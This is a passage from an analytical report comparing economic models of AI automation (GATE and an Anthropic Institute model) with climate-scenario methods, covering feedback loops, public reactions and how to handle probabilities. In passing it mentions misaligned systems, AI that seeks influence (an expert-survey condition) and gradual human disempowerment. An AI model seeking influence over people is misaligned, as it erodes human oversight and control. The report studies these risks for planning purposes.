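where a dot means the rate of change, $C$ is effective compute, $S$ is the efficiency of software, $\delta$ is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year (about 30%), $I$ is effective spending on new chips and $H$ is the computing power a dollar buys. $I$ is lower than the amount actually spent, because expanding quickly runs into shortages. The equation also shows a difference between two kinds of progress. Better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware only helps when someone buys new chips.

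Research spending $R$ improves software:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi} R^{\lambda}.$$

If $\phi$ is positive, each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Hardware progress follows an equation of the same form. Both slow further as they approach physical or mathematical limits.

Part of the effective compute goes into training, which adds to the size of the largest training run, $C_T$, and the rest runs finished models. A model can also do harder tasks if it uses more compute on each one, so GATE multiplies $C_T$ by a factor that accounts for the extra compute per task. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much compute per task has the same effect as making the training run ten times larger.

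The result, $C^*$, determines what share of all labour tasks AI can perform. Below a starting threshold the share stays at its initial value $f_0$, and above an upper threshold it is 100%. In between it rises with the logarithm of $C^*$:

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log C^* - \log C_{\text{start}}}{\log C_{\text{full}} - \log C_{\text{start}}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that AI can already do 10% of tasks, that this share starts to rise at $10^{30}$ calculations, and that full automation takes $10^{36}$. With the tenfold bonus, a training run of $10^{32}$ calculations counts as $10^{33}$. That is halfway between the two thresholds on a logarithmic scale, so AI can do 55% of tasks. Each further tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and moving them can change the date of full automation by many years.

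GATE then converts the computing power spent on running AI into "digital workers". For each task, it divides the available computing power by the amount needed to replace one person. Leaving out land and other fixed resources, which the default settings ignore, output is

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^{f}(L_i+N_i)^{\rho}\,di+\int_f^1 L_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\rho}K^{\alpha},$$

where $L_i$ and $N_i$ are the human and digital workers on task $i$, $K$ is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and $A$ is the general level of technology, which stays constant. The parameter $\alpha$ describes how much output depends on capital. The parameter $\rho$ is negative, which means that tasks complement each other and a shortage of workers on one holds back the rest.

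The default values are $\rho = -0.65$ and $\alpha = 0.35$. Suppose an economy in which only people work gains unlimited digital workers for half of all tasks but no extra capital. Output doubles if the displaced people never find other work, and roughly triples if they all move to the other tasks. The gain is finite because the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck. Once AI can do every task, that bottleneck disappears, and the economy can add workers by building computers.

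In GATE, a hypothetical social planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, choosing the split that gives people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner normally looks about 80 years ahead and, unlike real investors, knows in advance how AI will progress. Users can make the planner less sure that full automation is possible, or less aware of the benefits of research. Either change tends to reduce investment.

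Erdil and colleagues list many other simplifications, which could bias the results in different directions. Ignoring shortages of training data could make automation arrive too early in the model, while leaving out AI's contribution to general science could make growth too slow. GATE also ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, so it cannot describe a world where AI is excellent at writing software but very bad at plumbing.

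### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), users enter what AI can do and how widely people use it, and the model calculates the effects on the American economy up to 2030. The model does not explain how investment produces better AI.

The Anthropic Institute published the model in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI systems that do the kind of work the model covers, so it has an interest in how powerful and manageable readers think such systems will be. It also supplied some of the data. Korinek and colleagues use records of how people use Claude to estimate how much work AI already affects and how often it works without a person, but Claude's users may not be typical. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of Anthropic or the institute, and sceptical readers can enter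 their own assumptions in an online tool. The figures for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to them.

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% have cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which AI can affect directly. The rest, including builders and electricians, have jobs that AI does not directly affect. Four inputs describe how AI changes production: the share of the economy's tasks it affects ($m$), how often people use it for those tasks ($d$), the logarithm of the productivity gain from each use ($a$), and the share of use that automates tasks rather than helping workers do them. A fifth input sets how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.

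The increase in total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, is roughly

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L\, m\, d\, a,$$

where $s_L$ is labour's share of income, initially 60%. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, considerably more, because automation also increases the demand for capital. Investors supply almost 14% more of it, and many of the workers whom AI displaces produce something else.

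Wages in cognitive jobs fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so companies lay people off. An unemployed software engineer would need time to become an electrician. The scenarios differ in how hard it is for workers to change occupations as well as in what AI can do.

| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
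| How often people use AI for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
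| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers receive 45% of total income instead of about 60%. As a group, they therefore earn almost exactly what they would without AI, and owners of capital get nearly all of the gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers, and they note that no country has made transfers of that size in response to new technology.

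AI speeds up innovation surprisingly little in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, partly because physical work still slows research down. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound. The model includes gains from AI improving itself only if users build them into their productivity assumptions.

### Disagreement within one model

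Korinek and colleagues also vary some economic assumptions within each scenario. Depending on how easily investors can supply more capital, GDP is 6.4% to 10.0% higher than without AI in the substantial scenario, and 21.3% to 43.3% higher in the extreme scenario. These ranges do not overlap, so GDP is higher in the extreme scenario under all the capital assumptions they tested.

Wages are much less certain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage could be between 9.2% below and 30.1% above its path without AI. The substantial scenario's range, 1.6% below to 5.6% above, falls entirely within this one. A planner could rely on the model's ranking of the two scenarios by GDP but not by wages. These tests still understate the uncertainty, because a model with a different structure could produce results outside both ranges.

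The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 who answered all the necessary questions. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from about 3% to 19%. The equations were the same in every run, so all of that spread comes from differences in respondents' expectations. The SSP teams instead gave one storyline to several models.

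The public's median result matches the substantial scenario, but for different reasons. The typical respondent expects AI to affect 44% of tasks, compared with 30% in the scenario, but expects less of its use to be automation. The same GDP forecast can therefore come from quite different expectations about the technology.

### Why the two AI models are hard to compare

The two models overlap less than their subject suggests.

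| | GATE | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | The world | The United States |
| **Horizon** | Usually about 80 years | 2030 |
| **AI capability** | Follows from investment | Users enter it |
| **What AI can eventually do** | All labour tasks | Cognitive tasks, about 62% of the total |
| **Productivity growth without AI** | None | About 1% a year |
| **Main results** | Output, consumption, investment, computing power, automation | GDP, wages, labour's share, unemployment |

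GATE does not calculate wages, so it has no labour share to compare with the 45% in the extreme scenario, and it has no unemployment rate. Users can assume that displaced workers either move instantly to other tasks or never work again, but they cannot choose anything in between.

Even GDP results must be compared with care, because the baselines without AI can differ. Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with an economy that grows by 2% a year without AI. GATE holds general technology constant, so its economy would grow more slowly without AI. A GDP "10% above the path without AI" would therefore be measured from a different path in each case.

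"Automation" is the easiest term to misread. In GATE, it usually means the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks, but people use it only 60% of the time and 90% of that use is automation, so AI does 27% of the work by itself. The same situation could therefore appear as 50% in one model and 27% in the other, and a reader might mistake this difference in definition for a difference in assumptions about AI.

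The models are not fully independent either. Erdil and colleagues thank Korinek and Jones for feedback on GATE, and Korinek and colleagues use GATE as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

### A shared input table

Erdil and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had too few exercises comparing models of AI automation. Such an exercise could follow the SSP protocol by fixing the inputs that describe the storyline and leaving open the quantities on which the models are meant to differ.

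The table does this for "A bright winter", the ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario in which progress stalls and adoption is slow. The shared values are illustrative. Several come from the Anthropic Institute's model, whose modest scenario is similar.

| Input | Shared value | Setting in GATE | Setting in the Anthropic Institute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and period | United States, 2026–2030 | Replace world totals for output, workers and capital | No change |
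| Growth without AI | 2% a year | Let $A$ rise to match | No change |
| Growth of the labour force | 0.33% a year | Change from 0.25% | No change |
| Capital's share of income before AI | 40% | $\alpha = 0.40$ | No change |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 | $\rho = -1$ | No change |
| Work that AI does in 2030 | 4% | Enter the path of $f$ directly | $m = 0.2$, $d = 0.2$ |
| AI that assists workers | None | Already absent | Automation share of 100% |
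| New tasks for people | None | Already absent | Zero |
| Cost saving when AI does a task | 26% | Adjust the computing power each digital worker needs | $a = 0.30$ |
| New AI policy | None | No limits or taxes on computing | No change |
| Supply of capital | Free | Planner's investment | Response to higher returns |
| Displaced workers | Free | Run both extremes | Job search |

Both models would then report GDP relative to their own run without AI, along with the amount of extra capital.

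GATE does not include AI assistants or new jobs, so matching the two models' inputs requires removing both from the other model. By that model's approximate equations, this change alone raises the GDP gain in the modest scenario from 1.6% to about 3.8%, although AI does 4% of the work in both cases. Someone comparing the two models' published results could mistake an effect of this size for a disagreement about the economy.

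GATE's output equation allows a rough comparison without running the full model. Assuming no extra capital, adding unlimited digital workers on 4% of tasks to an economy without AI raises output by 2.5% if displaced people stay out of work and by 5.0% if they all move to other tasks. The other model's 3.8% falls between these, but this is weak evidence that the models agree, because GATE's calculation has unlimited AI labour and the other model's has extra capital. There is also little room for the results to differ when AI does so few tasks. At 30% of tasks, the same GATE calculation gives increases of 24% to 53%.

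Entering the automation path directly also bypasses the most distinctive part of GATE, which models how investment creates capability. A team could therefore run GATE a second time and let the model calculate the path. If the planner invested so much that AI was soon doing half of all tasks, the team would learn that the Plateau depends on an obstacle that GATE leaves out, such as the storyline's shortage of training data.

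### What neither model measures

Neither model includes cyberattacks, misaligned systems or accidents. Korinek and colleagues say they left out catastrophic risks. In GATE, more capable AI can only add to output, so the planner has no safety reason to slow down. Researchers therefore cannot use either model to place a storyline on the two challenge axes, however well they match the inputs.

Models such as GATE could still supply parts of a rating. A GATE user can limit the size of training runs and see how much consumption people lose. That loss would be somewhat like the cost of a carbon tax, and governments would probably find restraint harder if it were large. But GATE has a single planner and no rival countries, so it would leave out the fear of falling behind, which makes restraint hard even when people would lose little consumption.

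The Anthropic Institute's model covers only one part of adaptation, jobs, and a single indicator can mislead even about that. If wages in cognitive jobs adjust immediately in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6%, lower than without AI, but their wages are 42% lower than they would otherwise have been. A scenario team that scored adaptation by unemployment alone would rate this world as easy to adapt to. The model also leaves out cyberattacks on hospitals and water companies, so the score would be the same whether their software was well maintained or years out of date.

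## Whether society can be described separately from AI

Researchers who use the scenario matrix describe a society first, as if the hazard did not exist, and add the hazard afterwards. This works as long as the hazard would not change the society very much. If $S_t$ is the state of society in year $t$ and $H_t$ is the hazard, each influences the other:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, H_t), \qquad H_{t+1} = g(H_t, S_t).$$

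An SSP follows the first equation with the hazard held at its starting level. The description becomes less accurate as the real hazard moves away from that level, at a rate that depends on how strongly society responds.

O'Neill and colleagues accept that an SSP may not be plausible on its own, because researchers use it as a baseline for measuring the effects of warming and policy. A team writing AI scenarios could likewise hold AI at its 2026 level and use that as the baseline. But the challenge ratings should show how well a society would cope when the hazard comes, and rating a society with 2026-level AI is useful only if the real society still resembles it by then.

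### Why this works fairly well for climate

Warming builds up from many decades of emissions, so it changes little from one year to the next. Its average cost is also modest in some standard estimates. In the calibration used by *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, warming of 3°C reduces world output by about 3.1%. If income per person grows by 1.8% a year, a description of society that left out this warming would have it reach a given income less than two years too early. However, estimates of climate damage vary widely, and some places lose much more than the world average.

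According to *Climate Impacts in Scenarios* (Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers, 2026), the approximation is already less reliable at both ends of the emissions range. Economic models calculate emissions, climate models turn these into warming, and other models estimate the damage, but the damage never feeds back into the emissions. At the high end, a badly damaged economy might emit less than the scenario assumes. At the low end, scenarios rely on forests to absorb carbon dioxide, although fires and droughts could kill the trees. Most of the economic models also take economic growth as a fixed input, so a failed harvest cannot reduce it.

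Tebaldi and colleagues want several modelling teams to test how much this matters. Each team would calculate the warming from its ordinary run, apply a shared estimate of the damage to its modelled economy, and check whether emissions change much. If they do, the team would run the model again, updating the climate step by step. Brian O'Neill, one of the three researchers proposing this, helped design the framework and still treats the separation as something to test.

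### Why AI is harder to separate

AI influences society through several feedback loops, some of them fast. The shortest is in research, where AI helps developers build better AI. This loop is the easiest to handle because it can run largely inside AI companies, so a scenario team can include it in the description of the hazard without changing the description of the rest of society.

Economic growth is harder to separate from AI. AI raises output, and investors spend part of the extra output on more chips. GATE models this loop. A team that fixes GDP before choosing a level of AI has therefore already made an assumption about AI. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the American economy is about a third larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, so a GDP projection that left AI out would be badly wrong within four years.

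Another loop involves work and public finances. In the same scenario, a government that funds benefits from payroll taxes would have roughly the same revenue as without AI but three times as many unemployed people to support. Unless it also taxed the owners of capital, its capacity to adapt would fall when more people needed support.

AI also changes the power of the state, but it is hard to say whether the state will end up stronger or weaker. A government could use AI to find secret data centres or to monitor its critics. But the companies that supply the technology might gain enough influence to weaken the laws meant to restrain them. Fan and colleagues warn that misinformation, the market power of technology companies and social polarisation could undermine the institutions that countries need to solve shared problems. So the same society could find mitigation easier or harder once AI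 arrives.

Finally, AI changes a country's defences against it. The model that Project Glasswing's partners used to find flaws in their own software would have been just as useful to attackers. A team that rated a country's defences as weak before adding AI to the scenario could be too pessimistic if defenders use such models first, or too optimistic if attackers do.

### Adding AI to climate scenarios

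Carlsen and colleagues argue in their commentary that AI could alter every driving force in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, Carlsen (2024) adds that most sustainability scenarios fit six types, such as economic optimism or regional competition. None of the six centres on a new technology.

Whether society can be described separately from AI depends more on the speed and size of AI's effects than on their breadth. Electricity also affected nearly everything, so AI's potential to do the same is not enough to rule out a separate description. Two later studies quantify parts of the problem.

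Fan and colleagues used a United Nations index that combines digital infrastructure, skills and online public services. They estimated how the index depends on income per person, population and research spending, using data from 62 countries for 2003–2020 and a separate constant for each country. When a country's income rises by $10,000 per person, the index rises by about 0.1. For comparison, North America scored 0.92 in 2020. They then put each SSP's projections up to 2050 into this model.

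In SSP5, 5% of the people in these countries live in places with relatively low digital development in 2050, compared with 45% in SSP3. In SSP2, Sub-Saharan Africa does not pass North America's 2020 level until 2085, even though only two fairly rich countries represent the region. These are useful estimates of who might be left behind, but in the model income affects digital technology while digital technology has no effect on income. Fan and colleagues consider this limitation more fundamental than the uncertainty about AI breakthroughs. They checked the model against 2022 and found errors below 3%, which is encouraging for gradual change but is little evidence of how well the model would handle a sudden leap in AI. They think such a leap might require an entirely new scenario framework.

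*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* instead treats AI as part of society by adding an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate. In the model, AI speeds up productivity growth and automates work, which raises emissions. Its data centres add carbon dioxide emissions of their own, though AI also cuts emissions elsewhere and helps people adapt to climate change. The table compares two cases, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did and one in which it resembles an industrial revolution.

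| In 2100 | DICE without the AI sector | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Yearly emissions with weak climate policy, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming with weak climate policy | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Best carbon price, per tonne | $356 | $291 | $557 |

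The last row poses the most difficulty for anyone who wants to describe society before adding AI. Modest AI lowers the best carbon price because better adaptation outweighs the extra emissions, but much more powerful AI raises it by the end of the century. A climate planner therefore needs to know how strongly AI affects the economy to decide whether to aim for a higher or lower carbon price.

The growth rates also give a rough idea of how long a description without AI stays usable. At the rates in the table, AI would make people 10% richer than they would be without it in about 32 years if its effect resembled that of earlier information technology, and in just over four if it resembled that of an industrial revolution. The faster rate is a guess from history, since the researchers had little direct evidence for such a case. Their model leaves out income distribution, so it cannot represent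 a society in which the gains go to a few people and the rest turn against AI.

### When people react

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, focuses on that kind of reaction. Jedlička criticises storylines of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. Jedlička argues that these storylines contain many feedback loops that make matters worse but hardly any in which people notice the trend and resist it. Examples of such resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and recent strikes by writers who demanded rules on the use of AI.

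People can also react to AI before it arrives. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and may cause the failure. Expectations about AI could instead prevent the expected outcome, because people who fear superintelligence might stop anyone from building it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI development.

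Expectations about AI can change society even if the expected AI never arrives, which is a serious problem for a scenario matrix that describes the two separately. If a row assumes that AI progress stalls in 2028, people in that world may still have spent two years striking, changing careers or voting for new parties because they expected superintelligence. Some of these reactions are also hard to classify. A new law against dangerous AI belongs in the policy package, but a hospital whose nurses refuse to work with AI has changed without any new policy.

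The historical evidence that resistance works is mixed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and uses history to suggest possibilities rather than to make predictions. If AI strengthens governments enough to suppress protest, as one of the criticised storylines assumes, public objections might change very little. But scenario writers should explain why resistance fails instead of leaving it out.

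### Shocks within a scenario

Sudden events cause a related problem, already familiar from growth projections in climate research. *On growth projections in the shared socioeconomic pathways* criticises the SSPs for leaving out major disruptions to growth. As a result, even the lowest projections are too optimistic, and studies based on them probably underestimate the harm to the poorest societies. It recommends that projections include the likelihood of disruptions, informed by the political conditions that have held back growth in the past.

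Ross used cross-impact balance to test several kinds of disruption, running four types of simulation 500 times each with the scores from the simulated expert panel on Germany's energy transition. One type has only ordinary random disturbances. Another adds an unusually strong shock in 2030, a third compares three different tables of scores, and the last draws the scores at random, with more uncertainty in later periods.

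When the scores were uncertain, 2.8% of runs (14 of 500) ended with high emissions, an outcome almost absent from the other types of run. In the runs with the 2030 shock, an average of 43% of periods failed the consistency test, partly because the software limited how far the driving forces could adjust in each period. Ross also presents the numbers as an illustration. Still, they show a weakness in methods that keep only consistent worlds, since a society hit by repeated changes may spend much of its time in an inconsistent state.

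For AI, uncertainty about the scores may matter more than any single shock. For instance, rising unemployment normally goes with a weak economy, but in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario both unemployment and output rise. AI would then have changed how the driving forces affect one another, and a table of scores based on past experience would get the direction of the effect wrong. Ross's software can switch to a different table partway through a run, although the published example keeps each of its three alternative tables fixed throughout.

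### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to study a shorter period. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* stops at 2040, and the main AI storyline sets stop around 2030. This helps if AI changes society slowly, but in that case describing society separately from AI was fairly safe anyway. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, even five years may be too long, and a shorter study would miss most of what society could do to adapt.

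Branching storylines work better for public reactions, because a strike or an accident can send the same society in different directions. Jedlička recommends them but gives no systematic way to build them. The main difficulty is the number of branches, since ten yes-or-no turning points would produce 1,024 endings. A team could branch only where the reaction would change what a planner should do, much as CFG merged combinations that called for the same decisions. Even then, two teams would probably choose different turning points, which would make their studies harder to compare.

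A third option is to describe in advance only the features of society that change slowly. Everyone who will be 15 or older at the end of 2040 has already been born, so AI can do little to change the number of potential workers by then, short of a catastrophe or mass migration. Water pipes, hospital buildings and constitutions also tend to change slowly. O'Neill and colleagues originally planned "basic" SSPs with only enough detail to tell them apart, and "extended" versions with more detail for particular uses. An AI team could follow this plan by putting slow features in the basic version and adding jobs, growth and the number of developers only after choosing a level of AI.

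The drawback is that many of the indicators for the two challenges change quickly. Nobody can rate the lag of open-weight models or the share of displaced workers who find new jobs from a description of infrastructure and constitutions. The team would have to rate each combination of society and AI separately, instead of giving each society one position on the chart. This is less elegant than the climate design, but more accurate if AI changes how well the society copes.

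*How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* (Rylander, 2024) reports some more general options suggested by Carlsen. Researchers might give up on long-term scenarios, combine factors from a flexible database, or use AI to help write scenarios. The database would work well with the slow-features approach. The evidence for AI assistance is weaker. In a test that took less than 15 minutes, Carlsen asked ChatGPT to compare the SSP storylines, and it identified SSP2 and SSP4 as similar, which agreed with a numerical measure. But comparing finished stories is much easier than working out how a society would respond to AI that does not exist yet.

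The most complete fix is to update the ratings at each time step. A team would describe society in 2026, add two years of AI progress, rate the changed society and repeat. In the invented example below, a typical hospital takes 180 days to install an important software patch in 2026. The last column shows how long the hospital has before an open-weight model gives attackers the same skill.

| Days to install a repair | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | Days available in 2030 |
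|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI | 180 | 150 | 120 | 180 |
| Fast AI, staff accept AI repair tools | 180 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Fast AI, staff abandon the tools after a fatal error | 180 | 90 | 200 | 60 |

A team that kept the 2026 figure and added fast AI would conclude that the hospital finishes 120 days late. If the team updated the figure, it would find that the hospital finishes either 30 days early or 140 days late, depending on how the staff react. The 2026 figure would therefore be too pessimistic in the first case and slightly too optimistic in the second.

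Updating makes studies harder to compare, because societies that start out identical soon differ between rows. Researchers would have to share the starting conditions and the rules for how people respond, and those rules would often be guesses. Tebaldi and colleagues want to keep climate scenarios without feedback alongside the new ones, and AI teams should do the same. The simpler method is good enough if both versions give nearly the same answer, as they might in a five-year study of water pipes with slow AI, but the hospital team would need the updates.

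## Whether scenarios need probabilities and how they age

Updating a scenario step by step, as the hospital team would have to, produces more futures than anyone can prepare for, so planners will want to know which are likely. The developers of the SSPs published them without likelihoods so that users would consider all five. Critics answer that users then guess the likelihoods themselves and often treat an unlikely scenario as the expected one.

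### Testing the SSPs against history

The economist Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, argues that refusing to give probabilities makes scenarios hard even to discuss. Someone could claim that a one-in-a-billion world is as interesting as one with a 50% chance. To judge the SSPs, Welch splits emissions into three parts:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{population} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{person}} \times \frac{\text{emissions}}{\text{GDP}}.$$

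Welch takes population from United Nations forecasts and assumes that the historical trend in the two ratios continues, with random variation from year to year. The central projection for 2100 is 10.3 billion people with an average income of about $75,000, which leads to radiative forcing of about 6.5 watts per square metre. Welch considers forcing below 4.5 or above 7.0 very unlikely unless governments intervene.

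| Pathway | Income per person in 2100 | Chance of a lower income, according to Welch |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | $81,000 | 70% |
| SSP2 | $59,000 | 6% |
| SSP3 | $21,000 | Under 0.0000001% |
| SSP4 | $38,000 | 0.00055% |
| SSP5 | $140,000 | 99.998% |

Welch concludes that all five SSP baselines are implausible. Welch rejects SSP3, SSP4 and SSP5 because of their income projections, and SSP1 and SSP2 because of their technology projections, in which emissions per dollar fall to almost nothing.

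The case against SSP1 and SSP2 is weak. Welch tested the versions that reach 2.6 and 4.5 watts, which modellers produce by adding climate policy. Without new policy, SSP2 reaches about 6.5 watts, which is Welch's central estimate.

The income figures are also too confident, as Welch partly concedes, because they treat the average growth rate as known. The width of Welch's income range implies that growth varies by about 1.7 percentage points from year to year, so a 30-year average could easily be off by 0.3 points. Over the rest of the century, that error matters more than the yearly variation. A rough calculation that includes both gives about a 1 in 100 chance of an income as low as SSP4's, compared with 1 in 180,000 from Welch's figures, and a 1 in 60 chance of one as high as SSP5's, compared with 1 in 50,000. The chance of an income as low as SSP3's is still below 1 in 100,000.

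The critics who faulted the SSP growth projections for leaving out disruptions consider even the lowest incomes too optimistic, while Welch considers them far too low. Emissions forecasts also differ. Welch regards emissions below about 2,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 as very unlikely, but cites a similar model by Liu and Raftery with a median of 3,200 billion and a 95% range that starts at 1,870 billion. Much of that range is therefore below Welch's threshold.

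Welch's better point is that people may read scenarios backwards. A breakthrough in clean energy could produce low emissions in a society very different from SSP1, but people who see low emissions paired with SSP1 may conclude that they require a turn towards sustainability.

### The argument over high emissions

This dispute is most heated over the scenarios with the highest emissions, RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, which lead to about 4.5°C and 4.7°C of warming by 2100. Many researchers treated them as "business as usual". Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* reviewed five years of estimates of warming under policies already in force. The median is 2.7°C, and most central estimates are between 2.3°C and 3°C.

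Several things made the high scenarios less plausible. They assume a century dominated by coal, but coal use has been roughly flat since 2013, and companies may not be able to mine that much coal at a reasonable cost. In 2023, the world invested nearly twice as much in clean energy as in fossil fuels.

Defenders reply that nobody designed RCP8.5 as the expected case. Its developers placed it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature, whose median warming was about 4°C. Defenders also argue that high warming is more likely than RCP8.5's emissions, because current policies could still lead to 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming soils and forests release more carbon. Governments could also reverse those policies, especially in a world like SSP3. In a recent survey that Hausfather cites, 58% of IPCC authors thought there was at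 least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100.

This episode supports the critics only in part. RCP8.5 came with a rough likelihood from the start, and people still called it "business as usual". Publishing a percentile in a technical paper evidently isn't enough to prevent this, and putting "high-end case" in the name would probably have helped more.

It is also hard to say whether the old scenarios were wrong at the time. Hausfather thinks we largely can't know how much of the fall in expected warming came from climate policy and cheaper clean energy, and how much from poor assumptions. A reference scenario leaves out new policy, so the success of a new policy doesn't show that the scenario was wrong. Any probability given to such a scenario has to be conditional on governments doing nothing new. Likewise, if AI developers agreed to a strict limit and misuse stayed rare, a reference scenario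 with widespread misuse could still have been a good estimate of what would have happened without the limit.

### Three ways to handle likelihood in AI scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their OECD scenarios, and the British Government Office for Science says likelihoods are outside its scope. But the Office still makes judgements about likelihood in its key findings, where it expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030. In its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete in frontier AI. A careful reader could infer that the Office thinks this scenario fairly unlikely, but an official who read only the scenario summaries would miss this.

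Some researchers also ask experts. For *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) sent surveys to AI companies, universities, risk analysts and online forums. Respondents rated 47 possible conditions, such as an arms race. The researchers received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

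| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Very sudden progress ("fast takeoff") | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Arms race | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AI systems that seek influence | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Advanced AI in 20–40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The likelihood scores are better understood as a ranking than as probabilities, because the researchers told respondents to rate each condition by itself. The scores for the three arrival dates add up to 1.51, but the dates exclude one another, so their probabilities could not total more than 1.

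Kilian and colleagues rate a pair of conditions by averaging their scores, which creates another problem. Human-level AI scores 0.51 and a competitive race towards it scores 0.55, so the pair scores 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if they were independent. Averaging would therefore make a scenario with many conditions look far more likely than it is.

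A clustering algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups, which became the scenarios. The one with the greatest impact, Emergence, involves sudden progress in a non-Western country before 2042, and the researchers rate it somewhat unlikely. The algorithm groups conditions with similar scores, so they can end up together without any causal connection. In another scenario, Accelerating Change, safety standards are good despite intense rivalry, and a writer would still have to explain why. The survey is useful for learning what worried experts in 2022, but its numbers shouldn't be used in a cost-benefit calculation.

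A third practice is to use forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve attention, without optimising for one date or probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND, recommends this approach to planners. Military planners already work this way. They prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be extremely serious, without first agreeing on the odds. Language models wrote most of the paper's draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.

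Sarma and colleagues have good reasons to distrust precise numbers. Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it is a one-time event, and an analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Forecasts can also change what happens, as when chip companies used Moore's law, a prediction about their own progress, as a shared timetable. Knowing that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening also does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would reduce that risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment plan.

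### When a decision needs probabilities

Suppose a health ministry must decide how to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks. The invented figures below are total costs in billions of pounds, including damage from attacks.

| Plan | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 20 |
| Fund backups and faster repairs | 3 | 9 |
| Replace all old software | 8 | 8 |

If the ministry can't afford to lose more than £10 billion, it can reject waiting without knowing any probabilities. The other two plans keep losses within that limit in every scenario, so the ministry could choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easier to carry out.

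If the ministry wants the lowest average cost, it needs an estimate of $p$, the probability of fast progress, but a rough one is enough. Waiting costs $1+19p$ on average, backups cost $3+6p$, and replacement costs 8. Backups are therefore cheapest whenever $p$ is between about 15% and 83%, so the ministry would make the same choice whether experts put the probability at 30% or 60%.

Decision rules that avoid probabilities still involve judgement. A ministry that wants the lowest worst-case cost would replace all the software, since the most it could spend is £8 billion rather than £9 billion. But this saves only £1 billion if progress is fast and wastes £5 billion if it is slow. A ministry that wants to minimise regret, the difference in cost between its plan and the one that turns out best, would choose backups, which have a maximum regret of £2 billion.

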